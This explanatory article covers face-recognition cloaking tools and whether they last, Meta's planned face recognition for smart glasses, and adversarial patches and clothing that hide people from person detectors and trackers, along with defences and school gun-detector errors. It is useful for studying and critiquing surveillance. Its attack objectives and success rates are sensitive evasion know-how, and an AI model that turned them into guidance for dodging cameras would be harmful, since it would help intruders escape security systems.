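Facebook's tag suggestions saved people from typing in a name for each face in the pictures they uploaded. Facebook computed a template of each user's face from pictures already tagged with that user's name. When someone uploaded a new picture, the software compared the faces in it with the templates of the uploader's friends. If it found a close match, it suggested a name, which the uploader could accept or reject.

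Searching only among a user's friends kept mistakes rare. With 300 friends and a false match rate of one in 10,000 per comparison, a stranger in the background would have about a 3% chance of being tagged as a friend.

A wrong tag seldom did much harm. The uploader usually knew who was in the picture, and someone who found her name on another person's face could remove it. If nobody noticed the mistake, she might be linked to a party she never attended. Correct tags did more lasting damage to privacy, because each one linked a name to a face in a picture that other people might be able to copy.

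Facebook closed the feature in 2021. nextpit's *Minority Report in Real Life* attributes this to massive lawsuits and reports that the company deleted more than a billion templates. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), Facebook itself said it needed to find "the right balance" for a technology that raises privacy and legal concerns. Facebook did not delete the photographs, so anyone who had copied them could compute new templates.

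### Searching the web for a face

Clearview AI is an American company whose customers include police forces. By 2020 it had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, according to *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020). A search compares one face with these photographs and returns the closest matches and their sources. PimEyes offers a similar search to the public.

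These services don't need many pictures of a person. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a review of tools against face recognition, mentions that Clearview once identified someone from a single stored picture that showed the person's faint reflection in a mirror.

Lookalikes are hard to avoid in such a large gallery. Even at a false match rate of one in a billion, a search of 3 billion faces would return three strangers on average. Users can rule them out by checking the pages where the pictures appeared, but a careless user may not, and police have made an arrest based on photographs copied from Facebook. Correct matches are also dangerous for someone hiding from a stalker.

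### Face recognition in glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a built-in camera, on the Boston subway and used the face search engine PimEyes to identify strangers, MacRumors reports. According to nextpit, their system displayed the strangers' home addresses in real time. Their video of the experiment went viral. The experiment showed that someone could build such a system from products already on sale, but it didn't measure how often the system names the wrong person.

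Meta, Facebook's parent company, responded that a small white light on the frame shows when the glasses are recording. The light helps only people who notice it and know what it means. Horne (2026) reports in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that some owners now physically disable the light.

Meta has itself been developing face recognition for the glasses. According to MacRumors, The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company had been discussing the feature, known internally as Name Tag, since early 2025. An internal document from May 2025 described a plan to offer it first to attendees of a conference for the blind, but Meta did not do so. According to the same document, critics in civil society were expected to have "their resources focused on other concerns" at the time of the launch.

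In June 2026 WIRED found code for Name Tag in the Meta AI app, which owners use with the glasses. The feature did not appear to be enabled, Horne writes, but Meta had added core components as early as January. Meta said it was still only exploring the technology. Its manufacturing partner sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, and nextpit expects existing models to get the feature in an update, so it could reach many cameras quickly.

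Name Tag's error rate would depend on whom Meta lets it recognise. One option is people the wearer already knows on a Meta platform, which would make it much like tag suggestions. Another is anyone with a public account on a site such as Instagram, which would make the gallery far larger and false matches more common. Meta reportedly doesn't intend to let wearers look up everyone they meet, but the students showed that wearers can already send the picture to another service.

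### How a cloak works

Fawkes, a free program that Shan and colleagues developed at the University of Chicago, slightly alters photographs before their owner posts them. The alteration, which they call a cloak, moves the photograph's template towards another person's. A recogniser built from copies of the cloaked pictures therefore links the owner to the wrong template, and it should fail to name her when she walks past a camera undisguised.

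The program first picks a target from a public collection of faces. It chooses the candidate whose average template is farthest from the templates of the user's own photographs. For each photograph $x$, it then takes a picture $x_T$ of the target and looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|f(x_T) - f(x+\delta)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,\, x+\delta) < \rho.$$

Here $f$ is a face recognition network, $d$ measures how different the two versions look to a person, and $\rho$ is the largest visible change the user will tolerate. Finally, the user posts only the cloaked versions and removes her name from pictures that other people have posted.

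Suppose templates have two numbers instead of 512. Alice's real face gives (1, 0), but her cloaked photographs give (0, 1), so the recogniser stores (0, 1) under her name. The gallery also contains Bob, at (0.6, 0.8). When a street camera photographs Alice, her picture scores 0 against her own entry and 0.6 against Bob's. The system names Bob if the threshold is below 0.6 and nobody if it is higher.

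Wenger and colleagues point out that if someone who uses a cloaking tool commits a crime, the police may arrest another person whom face recognition wrongly identifies as the culprit. They call for urgent study of this risk, which is greater for people of colour because face recognition misidentifies them more often.

Cloaking is a form of poisoning, which means tampering with the data used to build a recogniser. Evasion instead changes a picture submitted to a finished recogniser, for example when the person in it wears patterned glasses. Poisoning is meant to protect every later picture of the face, including ones the person doesn't know about, but it has to happen before anyone copies the uncloaked pictures. Evasion protects only the altered picture, though it can work for someone whose real face is already in the gallery.

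LowKey, by Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, is also meant to corrupt the gallery, but it has no target person. It pushes the template away from the original in any direction that works. Leaving out scaling factors, it looks for the altered photograph $x'$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i} \Big(\|f_i(x) - f_i(x')\|^2 + \|f_i(x) - f_i(G(x'))\|^2\Big) - \alpha\, D(x, x').$$

The sum runs over four networks $f_i$, because the user doesn't know which one the operator uses. $G$ blurs the picture slightly, so the alteration also survives smoothing. $D$ measures the visible difference, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily to penalise it.

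The alteration is much more effective when it is computed on several networks. When the team used only one, other networks still placed the right person among their 50 closest matches for up to 53% of new photographs. With all four, that fell to between 2.4% and 4.2% on networks the team had not used to compute the alteration.

### Protection rates in 2020 and 2021

In laboratory tests, Shan and colleagues measured how often a recogniser built on cloaked pictures misidentified new, unaltered pictures of the same person. When the user and the operator had the same network, the recogniser was wrong every time. The first cloaks worked less well when the networks differed. The team then computed new cloaks on networks that adversarial training had made harder to fool, since changes that fool such networks tend to fool others too. This raised the misidentification rate to between 95% and 100%.

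The rate also depended on how many people were in the recogniser. With only two, it was 68%, because often nobody was closer to the user's real face than her own false entry. With more than six, it was above 99%, and a web search covers far more people than that.

The team also tested three commercial services, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Face++, with photographs of one of its members, using 50 to build the recogniser and 32 to test it. The hardened cloaks prevented recognition in all 32 test pictures on all three services. The ordinary cloaks prevented it in 100% of the pictures on Azure, 34% on Rekognition and 0% on Face++. In further laboratory tests, blurring, added noise and image compression did not remove the protection without making the recogniser worse at identifying everyone else.

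Cherepanova and colleagues considered these tests too easy. The gallery for the commercial services held only 50 pictures, and only the top match counted, whereas police often look through a longer list. They also found the cloaks more visible than claimed. Their own test used pictures of 530 celebrities, 100 of whom they protected. For Amazon, they added a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often the services recognised new photographs of the protected people.

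| Protection | Amazon, top match | Amazon, top 50 | Microsoft, top match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, highest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes gave perfect protection against Amazon and Microsoft in its developers' test but very little in a rival team's test. The rival team stood to benefit from that result, but it tested 100 people, while Fawkes's developers tested one.

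In harder tests by the Fawkes team, the protection rate fell below 39% when more than 15% of the user's photographs were uncloaked. The team's remedy was a second account under another name, with pictures altered so that their templates were close to the user's real one. This kept the rate above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's own pictures were uncloaked. Against a network with far more adversarial training than the user's own network, the cloaks worked only 64% of the time unless the user accepted more visible changes.

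### The user has to commit first

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that no such cloak can protect people for long. Once somebody has copied a cloaked photograph, its owner can't change the cloak on that copy. The operator of the recogniser can then study the cloaking tool, train against it or keep the pictures until a better network is available. To work, the cloak has to fool every network that anyone applies to the picture for as long as the owner's face stays recognisable.

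Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a new network defeats a particular cloak. The chance that the cloak still works after ten years is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If the user switches to a better cloak, it protects only her new pictures, and the operator can use the old ones instead. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there is no arms race, because better cloaks cannot keep up.

In evasion, the order of moves is reversed, because the operator has to choose a defence first and the attacker can adapt to it. But an operator who keeps the footage can search it again years later with a better network, which puts the person who wore the disguise in the same position as someone who posted a cloaked photograph.

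They tested both ways of defeating a cloak on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they altered all the pictures of one celebrity that the operator would collect, then tested whether the recogniser could identify that person in unaltered ones. They did this for 20 celebrities. Against an ordinary network called WebFace, the cloaking tools worked fairly well, with error rates between 55% and 77%, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

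An operator can adapt by downloading the cloaking tool and training on its output. Researchers ran Fawkes and LowKey on pictures of up to 265 other celebrities and trained the network to treat the altered and unaltered versions as the same person. The network's error rate for protected people was then no higher than for anyone else. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attacker can respond to each change in the network. A tool that added secret random variations for each user might resist this training, but nobody had designed one, and the operator could still wait for better recognition networks.

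The team also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people. It caught 99.8% of the cloaked pictures of 20 other people, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. An operator could use it to throw out cloaked pictures and keep any clean ones, and the police could use it to single out people who had tried to hide. A detector trained on Fawkes pictures recognised LowKey pictures almost perfectly, but one trained on LowKey pictures found only 44% of the Fawkes pictures.

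A face search operator can overcome cloaking without effort by waiting for newer networks. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one network, the one it was designed to fool. An update in April 2021 produced a 100% error rate on its new target and also worked on several older networks, but it failed against MagFace, a network published a month before the update. People who had used the original could not protect themselves by switching to the update. When half of a person's pictures had the old cloak and half the new one, the error rate on the update's target was 6%.

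LowKey was more robust and still worked against MagFace. The team defeated it by adapting CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, to faces. The adapted model recognised 84% of the pictures of people protected by LowKey, though its 16% error rate was about twice its usual rate.

An experiment with ordinary object photographs suggests that this decay is general. Researchers altered pictures to fool four networks available in 2015. A network from December 2015 had the right answer among its top five guesses for 36% of the altered pictures, while one from October 2020 did so for 86%.

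An operator might hesitate to use a more robust network if it were less accurate on unprotected people. The team therefore ran the most accurate network first and used the robust one only when the best match had a low score. A cloaked template tends to be far from everyone's, so a search for a protected person usually finds no close match and goes to the second network. Fewer than 2% of searches for unprotected people need the extra step.

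Even a perfect cloak would come too late for most people, because unaltered photographs of them are already online. One such photograph is enough to defeat the tools the team tested. In the example with Alice and Bob, suppose a friend posts an unaltered picture of Alice with the template (0.8, 0.6). The street camera's picture scores 0.8 against it, which is higher than Bob's 0.6. An operator could also use only pictures from before the first cloaking tools appeared. Those pictures will stay useful for years, because face recognition can reliably match a person of 30 with pictures taken at 20.

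The experiments used curated, ready-cropped celebrity photographs and only one protected person at a time, which probably made the operator's task easier, but counting only the top match made it harder. More realistic pictures would change the error rates, but the user would still have to choose a cloak before the operator responds.

### What the defenders reply

Shan and colleagues had conceded from the start that Fawkes was not "future-proof" and that a later workaround could expose pictures people had already posted. They called Fawkes a necessary first step and expected cloaks to evolve along with recognisers. At the launch in 2020, Ben Zhao, one of the developers, told the University of Chicago computer science department's news service that there might be short-term countermeasures but that tools like Fawkes would have a significant role in the long run. His comment came before the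 objection and doesn't resolve the problem of photographs already posted.

By late 2021 members of the Fawkes team had largely accepted the criticism. Wenger and colleagues wrote that none of the existing tools gave strong protection against recognisers that keep improving, and that an operator who already has someone's picture can keep trying to break the cloak. They saw more promise in having online platforms do the cloaking. A platform can alter every picture of a person, including those posted by friends, and limit mass copying of its pages. It could also coordinate many users' alterations so that wrong faces displace the right one in search results.

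*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a method that social media companies could use to make pictures less useful for training a recogniser. This would deal with the friend's unaltered picture, but not with old copies or better networks. The method reduced recognition of the protected people to 8%, half the rate under an earlier method. The comparison measured how well the alterations disrupted training, not whether an operator could learn to undo them.

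A more modest defence of cloaking is that many people who copy photographs won't bother to adapt to it. This is plausible, and a cloak may well stop an amateur with an old network. But a commercial search service upgrades its software anyway, and each upgrade may remove the protection without the company knowing that anyone used it.

Cloaking can also make people worse off. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that people who trust the tool will post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline. The first version of Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. BGR was still recommending the program several years after its launch, in *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*.

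### Painted faces and removed identities

Altering one's own uploads doesn't protect against photographs taken by a stranger's camera glasses. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) propose painting stripes or chevrons on the face. An optimiser adjusts only the pattern's colours, angle and width to make the painted face's template less similar to that of the unpainted face. One pattern is meant to work for everyone, so users don't have to compute their own.

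In simulations, how well a pattern worked varied greatly between networks. With colours restricted to a fixed list, a chevron pattern computed on a version of FaceNet reduced that network's recognition rate to 3.7%. But TransFace, which uses the newer transformer design, still recognised 70.8% of the painted faces, and a third network recognised 83.1%. Without the colour restriction, the rate fell to 36.4% for TransFace and 57.9% for the third network.

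The team also took 1,120 photographs of 20 people wearing three patterns, a large test for this field. The simulations had overestimated how well the patterns worked but mostly ranked them correctly. The recognisers were trained on ordinary collections of real or synthetic faces, so the experiment tested whether a pattern transfers between existing networks. An operator who expected painted faces could train a recogniser on examples of them, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with cloaks. The wearer could then change the pattern, but could not change it in footage the operator had already saved.

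De-identification removes the identity from a picture, for example by replacing the face with an artificial one that keeps the expression. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) reviews 112 methods, which act before the picture is taken, inside the camera or afterwards. Under its definition, a de-identified face should match neither its owner nor anybody else. People may not recognise the owner either, so de-identification suits medical images or street footage better than holiday pictures for friends.

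They require the result to hold against any recogniser, including future ones, which tests on a handful of current networks cannot establish. They also find that researchers evaluate these methods inconsistently, and they call for common benchmarks. Methods applied after the picture is taken are the most vulnerable to re-identification, because an identifiable original exists first. A camera that never records an identifiable face avoids this problem, but someone trying to identify strangers won't want one.

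### Deletion and consent

Deleting a face template is more durable protection than cloaking, because even a better network can't match a template that no longer exists. This is true only if the operator also deletes the photograph or can't lawfully compute the template again. Shan and colleagues advised users to combine cloaking with legal rights to have pictures and tags removed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues went further and concluded that people need legislation instead of technical tools.

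Consent laws apply before a company computes the template. Illinois requires companies to obtain written consent before collecting one and lets individuals sue companies that don't. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit brought under that law over its tag suggestions. The European Union's AI Act prohibits building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, even if the pictures are public.

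These laws work best against a large company with known products and money to lose. They work less well against a small search site in another country. Wenger and colleagues noted in 2021 that practically anyone with a powerful laptop and a collection of pictures could build a face recognition system. A victim may never learn that a search took place, and so cannot sue anyone over it.

Opting out of a face search is also awkward, because the operator generally has to keep a person's template to recognise her in every new picture it collects and leave her out of the results. If she asks the service to delete everything, she may reappear the next time it copies a page with her photograph. A rule that requires consent before collection avoids this, because the operator may not add her face until she agrees.

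Consent is even harder to get with glasses because a passer-by can't agree to Meta's terms as the wearer can, and the software has to compute a template of her face before it can check whether she has allowed anyone to recognise her. Limiting the gallery to people who have opted in would keep her name off the wearer's display if she hasn't opted in. The wearer could still send her photograph to a search service with no such limit, so a rule for the glasses protects her only if search services have to follow one too.

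## Printed patches that hide people from cameras

A person detector finds the people in an image before a face recogniser tries to identify them. Fooling the detector hides a person instead of changing who the software takes them to be. Software that counts visitors, follows people from frame to frame or raises an alarm over an intruder depends on detection, so it also misses anyone the detector overlooks. Since 2019 researchers have printed patterns on cardboard and clothing that make detectors overlook the person behind them.

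### A patch against one detector

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked YOLOv2, a detector that is now about ten years old. YOLOv2 divides the picture into a grid and proposes five boxes for each cell. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object at all, and a score for each class, such as "person" or "teddy bear". The attacker looks for the patch that minimises

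$$L = L_{obj} + \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv}.$$

The first term, $L_{obj}$, is the highest objectness score in the picture when the patch covers part of each person. The other two are the printability and smoothness penalties from the eyeglass research, weighted by the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The first term uses the highest score because several boxes usually cover the same person. Suppose three of them score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the detector reports anything above 0.4. A patch that reduces only the first score to 0.1 does not hide the person, because the detector then reports the second box. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes can overlap one person. The detector normally keeps the highest-scoring box and discards the others, so the attack has to suppress all of them. This makes a detector harder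 to fool than a classifier that gives one answer per picture.

Thys and colleagues digitally pasted their patches onto people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs and counted how many of those people the detector still found at a threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Optimised to lower the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Optimised to lower the product of both scores | 39.31% |
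| Optimised to lower the objectness score | 26.46% |

The detector scores 100% without a patch by definition, because the team used its unpatched results as the right answers. The noise patch is the more useful comparison because it also covers part of the body. It made the detector miss about 13% of the people, so the optimisation accounts for the further fall from 87% to 26%. Attacking the "person" score alone worked worst, and it tended to make the detector report some other object instead.

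Thys and colleagues also printed the patch and filmed people holding it. It seemed to work quite well when held in the right position, but the team did not measure a success rate for this test. Their patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

### From cardboard to clothing

A cardboard square is impractical to carry in front of the body for long, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues designed a T-shirt pattern in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019). They optimised it to lower the detector's highest "person" score, averaged over many video frames and over simulated folds, colours and lighting. Wu and colleagues printed patterns on sweatshirts, and *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) also accounted for folds and the curve of the body. The table shows how often the detector missed the wearer.

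| Clothing | Detector | Digital | Worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues, printed on a T-shirt by Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 24% | 18% |
| T-shirt by Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| T-shirt by Xu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |
| Sweatshirt by Wu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | measured differently | about 50% |
| *3D Invisible Cloak* | YOLOv2 | 86.56% | 77% moving, up to 100% standing still |

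These figures show what was possible against detectors that few people would install today, and the rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Xu and colleagues ignored any box that scored below 0.7, while the cardboard test used a threshold of 0.4. A person whose score the shirt reduced from 0.9 to 0.6 counted as hidden in Xu's test but would have been detected at the lower threshold.

Printed patches work less well in the real world than in digital tests for several reasons. Against YOLOv2, the T-shirt worked in 64% of frames indoors but only 47% outdoors, where the light changes more. When the wearer sat down and hid part of the print, success fell to 32%. The shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees from the front and four metres from the camera, but the success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees. A flat print loses only 13% of its apparent width at that angle, but a shirt curves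 around the body, so part of the pattern disappears from view. Beyond seven metres, the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly.

The two teams got different results from simulating folds. It raised the T-shirt's success rate when worn from 37% to 57%. But when Wu and colleagues added random crumpling to their optimisation, the result got worse, which they attribute to the problem being harder to optimise. They also photographed "paper dolls", printouts of people dressed in paper patches, some of which the team had deliberately crumpled. The patches did only slightly better on the dolls than on full-size posters, and worse than in the digital tests. The team concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera, through image processing, pixelation and compression. Both findings can be right, since T-shirts wrinkle, unlike posters.

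In a control test, the poster performed poorly when held upside down, even though its colours and shapes were the same. This suggests that the optimised pattern matters.

To address the problem of viewing angle, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, covered whole garments with a repeating pattern so that some of it faces the camera from every side. Most recent work on clothing follows this approach.

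### Thirty chances a second

A success rate per frame is a poor guide to whether somebody can walk past a camera. Suppose a patch hides its wearer in 60% of frames and the frames are independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second gives the detector 30 chances, and the probability that it misses all of them is

$$0.6^{30} \approx 0.0000002,$$

or about 2 in 10 million. Even a patch that works in 96% of frames would keep its wearer hidden for a full second only about 29% of the time.

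But consecutive frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same pose, light and distance. A detector that misses the wearer in one frame will probably miss her in the next. In the extreme case, the patch works throughout 60% of visits and fails throughout the other 40%, so the wearer has a 60% chance of staying hidden for a second. The same rate per frame is compatible with either figure and with anything in between.

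A patch is also more effective when the system requires more detections before raising an alarm. Operators may set such a rule to avoid false alarms from flickering boxes, requiring a detection in, say, 15 of the 30 frames in each second. If a patch hides its wearer in 60% of frames and frames are independent, the detector finds the wearer in 12 frames per second on average and reaches 15 in only about 18% of seconds. Over ten seconds, the chance of at least one alarm is still about 85%.

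Tracking software can make a patch less effective, as long as the detector finds the person in some frames. It links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each person. When a box goes missing, a typical tracker predicts the person's position from their earlier movement, keeps the path open for a short time and continues it if a matching box appears, so a half-second gap doesn't change the count of people. ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, also accepts low-confidence boxes if they fit an existing path. A patch that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.3 can therefore prevent an alarm while the tracker continues to follow the person.

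Patches can also target the tracker. *PapMOT* (2025) describes such patches and finds that disrupting how the tracker links boxes between frames matters more than lowering detection confidence. Against ByteTrack, the attack scored 52.6 on one measure without the term aimed at detection, but only 7.2 without the term that disrupts linking. The tracker steadily followed people behind plain white patches, plain black patches and an ordinary picture.

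Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, argue that clothing optimised frame by frame fails over a long walk, because a few bad moments give the wearer away. They therefore minimise a weighted sum over a whole simulated walk:

$$L_{seq} = \sum_t w_t\, L(x_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\gamma L(x_t)}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma L(x_k)}}.$$

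Here $L(x_t)$ is the detector's confidence in frame $t$, and a larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to frames with higher confidence. If two frames have confidences of 0.1 and 0.9 and $\gamma = 1$, their weights are 0.31 and 0.69, so the optimiser mainly lowers confidence in the second frame, where the detector would have found the person.

The team reports that the clothing reliably hid people who wore it indoors and outdoors, but it designed the pattern to fool YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. Its main success rate is still an average, the share of frames in which the wearer is hidden. A second measure, the detector's average confidence in the frames where the clothing works worst, is closer to what an intruder needs to know.

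### Newer detectors

Patches can still hide people from newer detectors when the attacker knows which detector is in use. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested digital patches on eight detectors. They report average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. In their test, average precision without a patch is 100% by definition.

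| Detector | Patch by Thys and colleagues | New patch by Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66% | 0.89% |
| YOLOv8 | 16.24% | 7.42% |
| YOLOv9 | 15.78% | 6.95% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41% | 28.40% |

The new patch simultaneously attacks the confidence scores, the positions of the boxes and the step that discards overlapping boxes. YOLOv9, the newest detector in the test, came out in 2024, so the results may not apply to a system bought this year. Part of the drop comes from simply covering the body. In the earlier tests by Wu and colleagues, a plain grey patch reduced YOLOv2's average precision from 63.6% to 48.0%.

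The printed version is less impressive as a threat to surveillance. Yan and colleagues measured its success from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and within 30 degrees of the front. They classify 1.5 metres as far range, but a camera on a wall or pole is usually several times farther away.

Clothing that covers the whole body hides people better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, filmed two actors turning in circles in a printed shirt and trousers. Faster R-CNN missed them in 96.06% of the images. In simulation, its average precision was 88.52% for clothes with a random pattern and 0.03% for clothes with the optimised one, so a bold pattern alone doesn't explain the result. But the researchers knew the detector they were attacking, which dates from 2015, and the actors were both young men 178 to 188 centimetres tall, which is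 a narrow sample.

Some recent patterns are less conspicuous. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds its pattern from small tiles that together look like ordinary camouflage, and reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. The team also had clothes made with the pattern and tested them at various distances and angles.

An attacker who doesn't know the detector is much less likely to succeed. The 2019 T-shirt hid people from a detector it was not designed for in only 10% to 13% of digital frames. Optimising it against both detectors together raised the digital rates to 53% for YOLOv2 and 47% for Faster R-CNN, though a shirt designed for just one detector did better against that detector. Newer patches appear to transfer better, but these results come from digital tests. In tests by Yan and colleagues, average precision stayed below 45% for every combination in which the patch was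 computed on one detector and tested on another. *VFACamou* (2026) also reports strong transfer for clothing patterns computed on Faster R-CNN or YOLOv8, which did better against other detectors than older patches repeated all over the clothing.

Someone buying a shirt advertised as hiding its wearer from cameras doesn't know which detector a shop or a city uses, and the operator can replace it without telling anybody. Famous patterns are a poor choice, as the 18% result for the cardboard patch on a T-shirt shows. A seller's claim means little unless the seller names the detector, its threshold, the distance and the angle, and compares the garment with an equally loud one that wasn't optimised to fool a detector. Ideally someone other than the designer would run the test, but most of the worn results above come from the designers.

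### Defences and their cost

The most common defence finds the patch and blanks it out before the detector processes the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on 11 detectors and 94 types of patch. The table shows the mean and worst-case average precision for detecting people.

| Defence | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
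| None | 30.74% | |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% |

The best three have nearly equal averages, but PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, so one second of video would take a quarter of an hour. NutNet was among the faster methods. PAD also did worse on photographs of printed patches, because it sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them.

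An attacker who knows about the defence can optimise the patch to defeat it. Zheng and colleagues found that this easily defeated SAC but hardly affected PAD, whose complexity makes it difficult to optimise against. Defences trained on garish patterns also tend to miss natural-looking patches. However, making a patch look natural weakens it, as it did with the eyeglass frames. One type of natural-looking patch left the detectors with an average precision of 73.48% even without a defence, compared with 33.89% for the patch by Thys and colleagues.

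A defence also has to be trained on enough kinds of patch. SAC scored 4.17% against the 2019 "invisibility cloak" pattern. After it was retrained on a wider range of patches that didn't include that pattern, it scored 71.29%.

Larger patches are harder to defend against. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. Against a patch of ordinary size optimised to beat the defence, the defended detector kept an average precision of more than 53%, compared with 37.30% for the undefended detector. This advantage disappeared when the patch was one and a half times as wide. The team then optimised one outfit against several defended detectors together, and it succeeded in more than 64.84% of images against each of nine defences, including SAC and NAPGuard. A defence that blanks out an entire outfit leaves little of the person for the detector to find.

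Certified defences can prove, for some people in some pictures, that no patch within stated limits would hide them from the detector. The best-known example, ObjectSeeker, runs the detector on many copies of the picture, each with a different part covered. If one copy covers the whole patch but leaves enough of the person visible, the detector can still find them. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), ObjectSeeker raised the share of cases with such a proof by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods and reduced performance on ordinary pictures by about 1%.

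The guarantee applies only within those limits. *DisPatch* (2025) notes that ObjectSeeker assumes a single patch per image and reports that it did much worse on pictures with several. Zheng and colleagues saw almost no drop with two patches but warn that the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. With one patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker's average precision was 69.16% and NutNet's was 87.42%. An operator therefore has to choose between NutNet, which usually works better, and ObjectSeeker, whose protection can sometimes be proven. Neither the proof nor the masking is likely to help much against a printed outfit, for the same reason that blanking out fails.

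A second camera can help detect someone wearing a patch, even if the detector can't resist the pattern itself. A camera at right angles to the first sees the side of the body, where a flat patch isn't visible, though all-over prints are designed to work from that angle too. A thermal camera records heat instead of colour, so a pattern that exists only in the ink should have little effect on it. However, *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch against infrared detection based on emissivity, which is how strongly a surface radiates heat. To evade a system that combines ordinary and thermal cameras, the wearer would need one outfit that works against both.

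Whether a second sensor is worth buying depends on how the operator combines it with the first. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the wearer has to fool both, but the operator gets false alarms from both. If both sensors must agree, there are fewer false alarms, but the wearer has to fool only the sensor that is easier to fool.

### Why a successful patch leaves few traces

Thys and colleagues imagined intruders sneaking past a camera behind a printed piece of cardboard. Crime reports are unlikely to reveal whether anyone does this. If the patch works, no alarm sounds and nobody has a reason to check the recording. If it fails, the police may arrest a burglar without ever asking why he was carrying or wearing the pattern. An absence of reports would therefore not show that patches fail in practice. It would not show that people use them undetected either, because a burglar can stay out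 of the camera's view or pick a building without cameras.

The patch's main weakness is that the camera still records the wearer. The patch hides people from software, but a guard watching the screen or a detective reviewing the footage can see them, and the pattern makes them easier to describe. It suits places where nobody looks at the footage unless an alarm sounds.

The printed clothing would give less protection to a protester who fears being identified afterwards. It leaves the face uncovered, so the police can run a separate face detector on the saved video even if the person detector missed the wearer.

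## Weapon detection in schools: the crisp packet and the missed gun

Some American schools run object detectors on their security cameras to look for guns. The two best-known failures of these detectors happened in 2025, and neither involved a printed patch or other optimised pattern. In January, a student killed a 16-year-old girl and then himself with a handgun in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, and the detector missed the gun. In October, the detector at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, reported a student's crisp packet as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

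Both schools used software from Omnilert, a company based in Virginia. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) cites the company's figure of more than 600 schools in 50 districts and describes how alerts are handled. The software examines footage from a school's existing cameras. When a possible gun scores above a set threshold, Omnilert staff look at the picture. If they approve the alert, it goes to the school's security staff, who decide whether to involve the police.

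### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside the school with three friends after football practice, waiting for a lift home. WMAR-2 News' *'I don't think a chip bag should be mistaken for a gun'* reports that he ate a packet of Doritos and crumpled it into his pocket, and that about 20 minutes later officers were pointing guns at him. He told The Baltimore Banner that they handcuffed him, bent him over a police car, searched him and found only the packet. In a lawsuit filed a year later, he and his friends say that officers handcuffed and searched all four.

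Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline in a joint statement with the police. The table adds details from the students' complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has yet ruled on the complaint.

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 pm | The software reports a gun with 90% confidence, and Omnilert's staff approve the alert | Complaint |
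| 7:04 | School and police staff receive the alert | District |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it | Both |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | District |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers | Complaint |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | District |

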